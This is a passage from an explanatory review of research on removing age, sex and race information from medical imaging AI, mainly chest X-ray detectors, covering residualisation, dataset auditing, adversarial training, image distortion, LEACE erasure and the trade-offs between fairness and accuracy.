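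Odds ratios don't fully explain why removing race had little effect. Age and race have similar typical odds ratios, yet removing age reduced performance eight times as much. This may be partly because the odds ratio for age compared the younger half of patients with the older half, which discards most of the information in a patient's exact age. The representation could still encode the difference between a 65-year-old and a 90-year-old. Race had only two groups, and only 20% of the X-rays came from Black patients, so race could provide less information about the findings.

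The relationship also varied between findings. Its direction was the same for nine of the ten. But a formula fitted to nine findings made useful predictions about the tenth only six times out of ten. The researchers recommend recalculating the odds ratios at each hospital to decide which attributes to check first.

### What a loss of 0.0015 can hide

A loss of 0.0015 is small, but race is too weak a predictor to have contributed much more. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.76, about the average for the racial groups in Kim and colleagues' study, and race has an odds ratio of 1.27 with the finding. The best possible use of race would then add less than 0.001 to the AUROC, by the same bell-curve calculation as for Glocker and colleagues' joint network.

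The measured loss is at least that large, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.0010 to 0.0020, excludes zero. The result is therefore better evidence that the models made slight use of race, or of features that differ between Black and White patients, than that they ignored race. The same calculation for heart failure gives a gain of about 0.003, far below the measured loss of 0.018. This supports the idea that removing information about heart failure also removes signs of the findings themselves.

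Kim and colleagues also tested whether removing information about race made the models perform more equally across racial groups. For each model and finding, they calculated the AUROC separately for White, Black, Asian and other patients, and subtracted the lowest from the highest. This race gap averaged 0.069 across nine models. In the six models used for the removal tests, it averaged 0.071 before information about race was removed and 0.070 after. Removing information about heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened the gap to 0.079, whether or not information about race was also removed.

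Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the gap doesn't come from a direct use of race. But removing race in this way could hardly have changed the gap. The final layer's score is a weighted sum, s = w·x + c, where x is the representation, w the weights and c a constant. If m is the average representation of a patient's racial group, then subtracting it gives

w·(x − m) + c = s − w·m.

The scores of all patients in a group fall by the same amount, w·m, so the patients' order and the group's AUROC don't change. Retraining the final layer changes the weights and can alter the order slightly, which is probably why the gap moved by 0.001.

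Removing race information does shift one group's scores relative to another's. This kind of shift can cause underdiagnosis when all patients share a threshold. To test whether encoded race contributes to underdiagnosis, researchers would need to compare each group's error rates before and after removing it. Kim and colleagues report large differences in error rates for the original models, with false positive rates differing by 0.14 to 0.17 across age and racial groups, but their main text doesn't report these differences after removing race.

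The gap of 0.069 also exaggerates how unequally the models ranked patients. When the researchers averaged the AUROC over all findings first, the racial groups ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767. The gap is the highest score minus the lowest, so it can never be negative, and chance variation in small groups tends to widen it. Groups with as few as 30 X-rays could be included. The share of X-rays with a given finding differed between racial groups by up to 20 percentage points, which Kim and colleagues think contributes to the gap.

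The researchers also removed several attributes at once. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered the AUROC by 0.026, but the gaps between sexes and age groups changed by an average of only 0.0003. Some individual gaps moved in opposite directions, with the effusion gap falling from 0.018 to 0.006 and the gap for atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, rising from 0.031 to 0.038.

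### Curves, fine-tuning and other hospitals

Residualisation removes only information that is encoded linearly. After Kim and colleagues applied it, small neural networks could still predict sex and race, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91. A detector that ended in a small network instead of a single layer might therefore still use this information.

To check whether this changed the ranking, the researchers removed five of the attributes with a non-linear method, which calculates many curved functions of the representation and then repeatedly deletes the directions that best predict the attribute. Heart failure and age again mattered most, and sex and race least. Removing sex or race had about a fifth of the effect of removing heart failure, whereas with linear removal, race had about a twelfth of the effect. The models may therefore encode some useful information about race in a form that the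 linear method misses.

The backbones in this study were also frozen. They had never learned from MIMIC-CXR's labels, so only the final layer could adapt to any link between race and disease at that hospital. Developers often adjust the backbone too. This is called *fine-tuning*, and it gives a network more opportunity to develop a shortcut. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one model, RAD-DINO, and found that its representation then varied in far fewer directions, but they didn't establish whether its dependence on sex or race changed. Yang and Brown and their colleagues trained their backbones on the disease labels, which may partly explain why their results differ from Kim's.

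Almost all of the evidence on residualisation comes from one Boston hospital, where 60% of the X-rays came from portable machines, often used for patients too ill to stand. A smaller check on CheXpert also found that removing race barely reduced performance and that a race gap remained. The link with odds ratios for conditions such as heart failure couldn't be tested there, because the public CheXpert data don't include the medical records needed.

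### Auditing the data before training

Researchers can also look for likely shortcuts before they train a network. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool for this developed by Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. ICT Health reported in July 2026 that the journal *npj Digital Medicine* had published the work (*New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*).

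G-AUDIT gives each attribute two scores. *Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis. It comes from the formula

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis Y and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. *Detectability* measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. Where the disease affects the image, the tool trains separate networks on patients with and without the disease, so that they can't predict the attribute merely by recognising the disease. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high.

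Drenkow and colleagues tested the tool on 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with the task of telling malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the photograph | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

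The year and the image size scored highest, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic took the photograph. ICT Health gives the example of one clinic that specialises in patients at high risk of skin cancer and another that treats the general public. If the clinics use different cameras, or only one puts a ruler beside the lesion, a network can learn to associate the camera or the ruler with cancer. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* cites a network that produced 40% more false positives when clinicians had drawn on the skin.

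To estimate the possible harm, Drenkow and colleagues added an obvious artificial mark to the photographs so that it correlated with malignancy about as strongly as the year did. When they reversed this correlation in the test photographs, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because a real attribute is harder to detect than the mark, and its link with disease rarely reverses completely between hospitals.

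A probe on the lesion classifier predicted sex with an F1 score of 0.77, even though knowing a patient's sex barely helps predict the diagnosis. Race is also easy to detect in chest X-rays but a weak clue to the diagnosis. In Glocker and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR test set, knowing whether a patient is Black removes less than 1% of the uncertainty about whether an X-ray has the effusion label. Race is therefore a less useful shortcut than a camera that only a cancer clinic uses, but a weak clue can still shift one group's scores.

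G-AUDIT examines only the data, so it can't show whether a trained network used a shortcut. *ShortKit-ML* presents a toolkit that applies several tests to a trained network's representation and checks whether their results agree. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of twelve tests falsely detected one, but seven or more never did so together. When the researchers added a weak signal, only five tests detected it, so a rule that required seven to agree would have missed it.

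## What happens when the information is removed?

Removing information about age, sex or race can spread a network's errors more evenly across groups of patients, though it usually reduces accuracy slightly. The improvement often does not carry over to other hospitals, and the methods that researchers have tried on chest X-rays do not remove all of the information.

Researchers can try to remove information about a patient's sex or race by distorting the images, training the network so that these attributes are hard to predict from its representations, or editing the representations after training.

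### Adversarial training

Adversarial training works like Brown and colleagues' age experiment when λ was negative. An extra final layer predicts an attribute, such as race, and the training program repeats two steps:

1. Adjust the extra layer's weights so that it predicts race better.
2. Adjust the backbone's weights so that the disease layer does better and the extra layer does worse.

Because the extra layer keeps getting better at detecting race, the backbone has to keep removing clues to it. The best-known version of this method is DANN, short for domain-adversarial neural network. A variant called CDANN compares only patients with the same diagnosis, so it doesn't penalise differences that exist only because one group has more disease. *Drop the shortcuts* points out that it is hard to balance removing race against detecting disease. A weak penalty changes little, and a strong one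 can also remove signs of disease.

Yang and colleagues (2024) tested both versions on MIMIC-CXR, along with methods that give some groups more weight in training. Ordinary detectors missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some networks trained with DANN closed that gap and had a similar AUROC. So did some trained with GroupDRO, one of the reweighting methods, so errors can be evened out without trying to remove information. The results were similar for other diseases and attributes, and for eye and skin images.

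Among the "no finding" networks, those with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis had lower F1 scores and larger gaps in calibration. A network is well *calibrated* if, among patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of disease, about 30% have the disease. The correlation between the underdiagnosis and calibration gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. When the calibration gap is larger, a doctor who relies on the exact probability, and not just on whether the network flags the patient, could be misled more often about one group.

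### Fair in Boston, unfair elsewhere

Yang and colleagues then tested the MIMIC-CXR networks on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that diagnosed well in Boston generally diagnosed well elsewhere too, but their fairness was much less predictable. For each of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, they correlated the networks' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps on the new data. The correlation was 0.98 for effusion and age. It was positive but below 0.5 in three other combinations, and negative in five, where networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

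The reason is that a new hospital can change the error rate of one group more than that of another. If the rates for groups A and B change by Δ_A and Δ_B, then

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + (Δ_A − Δ_B).

In one case, a "no finding" network trained on CheXpert underdiagnosed women and men almost equally at Stanford. On MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left it 3.2 points higher for women. Equal error rates at Stanford don't guarantee equal increases at another hospital. The hospitals also differ a great deal. For example, 40% of MIMIC-CXR images are labeled "no finding", compared with 10% of CheXpert images.

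Developers often have no data from the hospitals that will use their network, so they must choose a version using only their own data. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice, considering only networks with an AUROC close to that of the best ordinary detector. Choosing the network from which a probe predicted the attribute least accurately worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN gave the smallest average gaps at other hospitals. Plausibly, this is because a link between age and disease at one hospital may be weaker or reversed at another, and a network that encodes little about age is less affected by the change.

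The evidence for these two results is weaker than it looks. The researchers report p-values as low as 10⁻⁹⁴ and 10⁻¹¹⁷ from comparing only 42 combinations of dataset, disease and attribute. No test on 42 results per method could produce such values, so the calculation probably treated 1,000 random resamples of those results as separate observations. Race also had little influence on the averages. Of the five outside datasets, only CheXpert had race labels, so only eight of the 42 combinations can have included race, four of them together with sex.

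### Distorted images

*Drop the shortcuts*, a 2024 study by Wang, Kuo and colleagues, tried a method that needs no information about patients' race, age or sex. The researchers randomly distorted the training images by rotating them up to 90 degrees in either direction, slanting them, shrinking them to as little as 40% of their size, and bending them as a fisheye lens would. They reasoned that a clue that depends on a specific pattern would be harder for a network to learn if the pattern kept changing. The method can also be used without retraining, by averaging the network's predictions for 12 distorted copies of each new X-ray.

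Networks trained to predict race did much worse with distorted X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.71 for Asian patients, from 0.95 to 0.83 for Black patients and from 0.95 to 0.82 for White patients. For sex, it fell only from 0.992 to 0.986. The test images were distorted too, so part of the fall may come from those images being harder to read. Probes on disease detectors, which are more relevant, also predicted race, age and sex less well after training on distorted images.

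The effect on patients is much less clear. The next table gives the average gap between groups over ten X-ray findings, for detectors tested on undistorted images.

| Gap between groups | Ordinary training | Distorted training images |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, race | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| Error rate, age | 0.208 | 0.179 |
| Error rate, sex | 0.027 | 0.021 |
| AUROC, race | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| AUROC, age | 0.114 | 0.125 |
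| AUROC, sex | 0.010 | 0.014 |

The gaps in error rate all shrank, but the 95% interval for the racial gap ran from 0.010 to 0.100 before the change and from 0.007 to 0.097 after it. These intervals are too wide for a difference of 0.003 to mean much. The gaps in AUROC for age and sex grew. The error gap for sex shrank the most in proportion, by 22%, but distortion barely made sex harder to read from the images, so lost information about sex probably does not explain that improvement. The average AUROC for the findings fell from 0.744 to 0.724.

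Wang and colleagues saw larger changes in their networks for detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain MRI scans. Training on distorted scans cut the difference in error rate between patients under and over 75 from 0.273 to 0.128. But the test set had only 243 scans, many of them repeat scans of the same people.

### Linear erasure

A *linear eraser* edits a model's representations without changing the backbone. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced the most widely used one, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). They proved that linear classifiers can do no better at predicting an attribute than giving everyone the same answer if and only if every group has the same average representation. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible.

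For an attribute with two groups, the calculation comes down to three steps:

1. Find δ, the difference between the two groups' average representations, μ, the average over everyone, and Σ, a table of how the numbers in the representation vary together.
2. For each patient's representation x, calculate t(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). This is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and it measures how far the patient lies along the direction that best separates the groups.
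3. Replace x with x − t(x)δ.

The average of t(x) is 1 higher in one group than in the other, so the third step removes exactly δ from the difference between the group averages. In effect, t(x) is the score of a linear probe, and LEACE subtracts the part of x that can be linearly predicted from that score. Once δ, μ and Σ are known, the eraser works on new patients even if their race or sex isn't recorded.

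Askari and Golnari used LEACE to remove sex, race and age together from the representations of CheXpert X-rays. They then trained new probes on the edited representations. The table gives the AUROCs before and after removal.

| Model and probe | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.746 → 0.442 | 0.704 → 0.512 | 0.893 → 0.564 |
| BiomedCLIP, small network | 0.820 → 0.561 | 0.683 → 0.591 | 0.914 → 0.794 |
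| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.872 → 0.511 | 0.802 → 0.541 | 0.998 → 0.683 |
| RAD-DINO, small network | 0.853 → 0.692 | 0.804 → 0.666 | 0.998 → 0.994 |

Linear probes lost most of their ability to predict the attributes. The 0.683 for sex is still well above chance, possibly because the researchers fitted LEACE to single X-rays but tested the probes on each patient's average. The small network predicted sex from RAD-DINO almost as well as before, because it can also use non-linear differences between women and men.

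Askari and Golnari also trained small networks to detect disease from the original and the erased representations. They compared each age group's underdiagnosis rate with that of patients aged 60 to 80, and each racial group's rate with that of White patients, the largest group in each case. A gap of 0.167 means the group's rate was 16.7 percentage points higher.

| Group | BiomedCLIP | RAD-DINO |
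|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 → 0.054 | 0.136 → 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 → 0.035 | 0.069 → 0.051 |
| Black patients | 0.095 → 0.044 | 0.106 → 0.096 |

The improvement for patients under 40 is the best supported result. On BiomedCLIP, the gap shrank by 0.113 (95% confidence interval 0.073 to 0.153), and it shrank in all three training runs. For Black patients on BiomedCLIP, the interval included zero, so the narrowing could be due to chance. The AUROC for disease fell by about 0.02 on BiomedCLIP and 0.01 on RAD-DINO.

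These results suggest that the detectors had been using age. Young patients in CheXpert have the "no finding" label much more often than old ones, so a detector that uses age will tend to clear too many young patients. Erasing age should correct this, and should work better where less information about age survives. It did work better on BiomedCLIP, where the small-network probe's AUROC for age fell to 0.561, than on RAD-DINO, where it fell only to 0.692. On BiomedCLIP, the correction went too far for patients over 80. Before erasure, the detector cleared sick patients over 80 slightly less often than sick patients aged 60 to 80, and afterwards it cleared them slightly more often.

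Askari and Golnari report only the gaps, so a smaller gap could mean fewer false all-clears for young patients, more for older ones, or some of each. They also fitted LEACE to all 15,000 patients, including those in the test set, because they wanted to study the effect of erasure rather than propose a product. A hospital that applied LEACE to new patients might see less benefit.

The same study tested whether erasure protects privacy. In a *membership-inference attack*, an attacker tries to work out whether a patient's scans were in a model's training data, which might be easier if the representation reveals who the patient is. The researchers trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of the patients, and measured how well an attacker could use a classifier's scores to distinguish the patients in its training half from the rest. Erasing age, sex and race made almost no difference. For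 small networks, the attack's AUROC went from 0.698 to 0.700 on BiomedCLIP and from 0.907 to 0.913 on RAD-DINO. Shorter training helped far more. Cutting the RAD-DINO classifiers' training from 30 passes through the data to 5 lowered the attack's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.694, with no loss in disease detection.

### Why did Kim and colleagues see no narrowing?

Kim and colleagues found that subtracting each racial group's average representation barely changed the racial gap in AUROC. With fixed weights, the subtraction moves all of a group's scores by the same amount, so it can't change the group's AUROC, but it can change error rates. Suppose that one group's scores all rise by 0.5:

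| Patient | Has an effusion? | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| B | no | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | yes | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| D | no | −2.1 | −1.6 |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order before and after the subtraction, so the AUROC stays at 0.75. But suppose the hospital flags every patient with a score above 0. Before, it would flag one of the two patients with effusions and nobody else. Afterwards, it would flag both and also wrongly flag patient B. The error rates change a great deal, and comparing AUROCs would not show it.

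Their method has much the same limit for age. It subtracts an amount that depends only on the patient's age, so with fixed weights it can't reorder patients of the same age.

Unlike subtracting group averages, LEACE can change the scores of two people in the same group by different amounts. It subtracts t(x)(w·δ) from each score, where w stands for the final layer's weights and t(x) is computed from the patient's own scan. If w·δ is −1, and t is 0.7 for patient C and 0.4 for patient B, then C's score rises from −0.3 to 0.4 and B's from −0.2 to 0.2. C now ranks above B, which improves the group's AUROC, but other values could make it worse. Subtracting group averages also requires every new patient's race, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, whereas LEACE needs only the scan.

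The two studies don't contradict each other. Askari and Golnari measured error rates at a shared threshold, and their clearest result was for age. Kim and colleagues measured ranking within each group, and they most wanted to explain a racial gap. Kim and colleagues also used a single-layer classifier, while Askari and Golnari's fairness results come from small networks. Measuring both kinds of gap before and after both kinds of removal, on the same patients, would show how much each difference matters.

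### Equal representations, unequal errors

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue that removing the information is neither desirable in itself nor enough to make a network fair. Their paper replaces a 2023 preprint by Petersen and colleagues.

The core of the argument is arithmetic. Suppose that 30% of men and 10% of women have a disease. A perfect detector flags 30% of the men and 10% of the women. Now suppose that the network's representations have exactly the same distribution in both sexes, so that nothing about sex is left in them. At any shared threshold, the network must flag the same share of each. If it flags 20%, it misses at least 10 of every 30 sick men and wrongly flags at least 10 of every 90 healthy women. In general, if π₀ and π₁ are the shares of the two groups that have the disease, and e₀ and e₁ are the shares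 that the network gets wrong, then

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

LEACE makes only the averages equal, but it runs into a similar conflict. Suppose that a linear disease score averages a in sick patients and b in healthy ones, whatever their sex. The average score for men then differs from that for women by

(π₁ − π₀)(a − b).

Suppose a model's score averages 2 for sick patients and −2 for healthy ones, among both men and women. If 30% of men and 10% of women have the disease, men average −0.8 and women −1.6. An eraser that makes these two averages equal must either give sick and healthy patients the same average score or give different average scores to men and women with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the erased attribute and the disease are associated.

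They demonstrated this drawback on chest X-rays, using an attribute that isn't demographic. Doctors often insert a tube to drain the air of a pneumothorax, so a tube is strongly linked to the diagnosis. Erasing information about the tube with LEACE made pneumothorax harder to detect. He and colleagues then recovered most of the lost performance with a version that equalises the averages separately among patients with and without the diagnosis.

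Age and sex can also matter medically. Suppose that a hospital sees equal numbers of old and young patients, that 40% of the old ones and 10% of the young ones have a disease, and that an unclear shadow on an X-ray is twice as common with the disease as without it. An old patient with the shadow has a 57% chance of having the disease, and a young one has an 18% chance. A network with no information about age would give both patients 40%, which is too low for the old patient and too high for the young one.

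Sex directly affects breast cancer risk, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a network should rely on such an attribute only as much as its causal effect justifies. They note that any effect of race on disease may be indirect, for example through income, and may vary between places and over time. They leave it to the people who deploy a model to decide whether it should use race as a proxy for causes such as income.

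Both CDANN and the version of LEACE by He and colleagues compare only patients with the same diagnosis, which avoids the conflict over disease rates. But Parikh and colleagues warn that this can hide real differences in severity. If patients with the disease in one group tend to arrive at hospital later, when they are sicker, matching the two groups could give a severe case in one the same representation as a mild case in the other.

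### Removing some of it

Parikh and colleagues' X-ray experiments favor removing the information more than their theory does. They deleted half of the women's positive cases from the CheXpert X-rays to make the disease rates of men and women differ more. They then used fair normalizing flows, which reshape each group's representations until the two distributions nearly match. They matched the representations of men and women either overall or separately within each diagnosis.

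| | Probe's AUROC for sex | AUROC for disease | Gap in error rates | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fluid in the lungs (edema)** | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Matched overall | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Matched within each diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| **Enlarged heart** | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Matched overall | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
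| Matched within each diagnosis | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

According to the theory, matching the groups overall should create differences in error rates when disease rates differ between groups. Overall matching widened the gap in error rates in four of five datasets without images, such as census and credit records, and in one of them the gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31. But on the X-rays, it roughly halved the gap, and matching within each diagnosis nearly closed it. Calibration got worse in every case, as the theory predicts.

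Parikh and colleagues think that incomplete removal explains these results and may also explain the benefits reported earlier. In their view, ordinary networks encode sex more strongly than diagnosis requires, so removing the excess helps, but removing all of it would do harm. They therefore recommend keeping the least encoding that still allows accurate and fair predictions. The X-ray results fit this view but can't confirm that complete removal would do harm, because sex could still be predicted with an AUROC of about 0.6.

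A recent attempt at partial removal had a similar outcome. Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, trained a DenseNet with one branch for disease and another for age, sex and ethnicity, and penalised overlap between the two branches among patients with the same diagnosis. They also trained the model to represent patients from different groups similarly if they had the same diagnosis and similar-looking disease. On 34,809 CheXpert X-rays, the average gap in error rates across eight groups fell from 15.4% to 10.9%, while the AUROC for disease fell only from 0.838 to 0.834. But most of the information about sex remained, as a probe could still predict it with 83% accuracy, down from 86%.

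DANN did badly in the same comparison. It left the probe's accuracy for sex at 86% and the gap at 15.7%, and it lowered the AUROC to 0.818. Yang and colleagues had found DANN the best method for new hospitals, but they tried 12 settings for each combination of disease and attribute and kept the fairest network. Adversarial training seems to depend heavily on such tuning. Sun and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the gaps, so the difference between 15.4% and 15.7% may be due to chance.

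Removal is easiest to justify for a network that will move between hospitals and will mainly be used to decide which X-rays a doctor reads first. For that use, false all-clears matter more than exact probabilities, so some loss of calibration may be acceptable. Removal also doesn't require anyone to know which features of an X-ray reveal race. The main alternative is to leave the representation unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group. This can even out one kind of error directly, but it requires the hospital to know each patient's group and treat patients differently because of it.

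Privacy is another reason to remove the information. Hospitals increasingly share representations with other researchers instead of X-rays, and He and colleagues point out that recipients could use these representations to infer things the hospital never meant to disclose. Linear erasure offers weak protection against this, since a small neural network can still predict sex almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's representations after LEACE.
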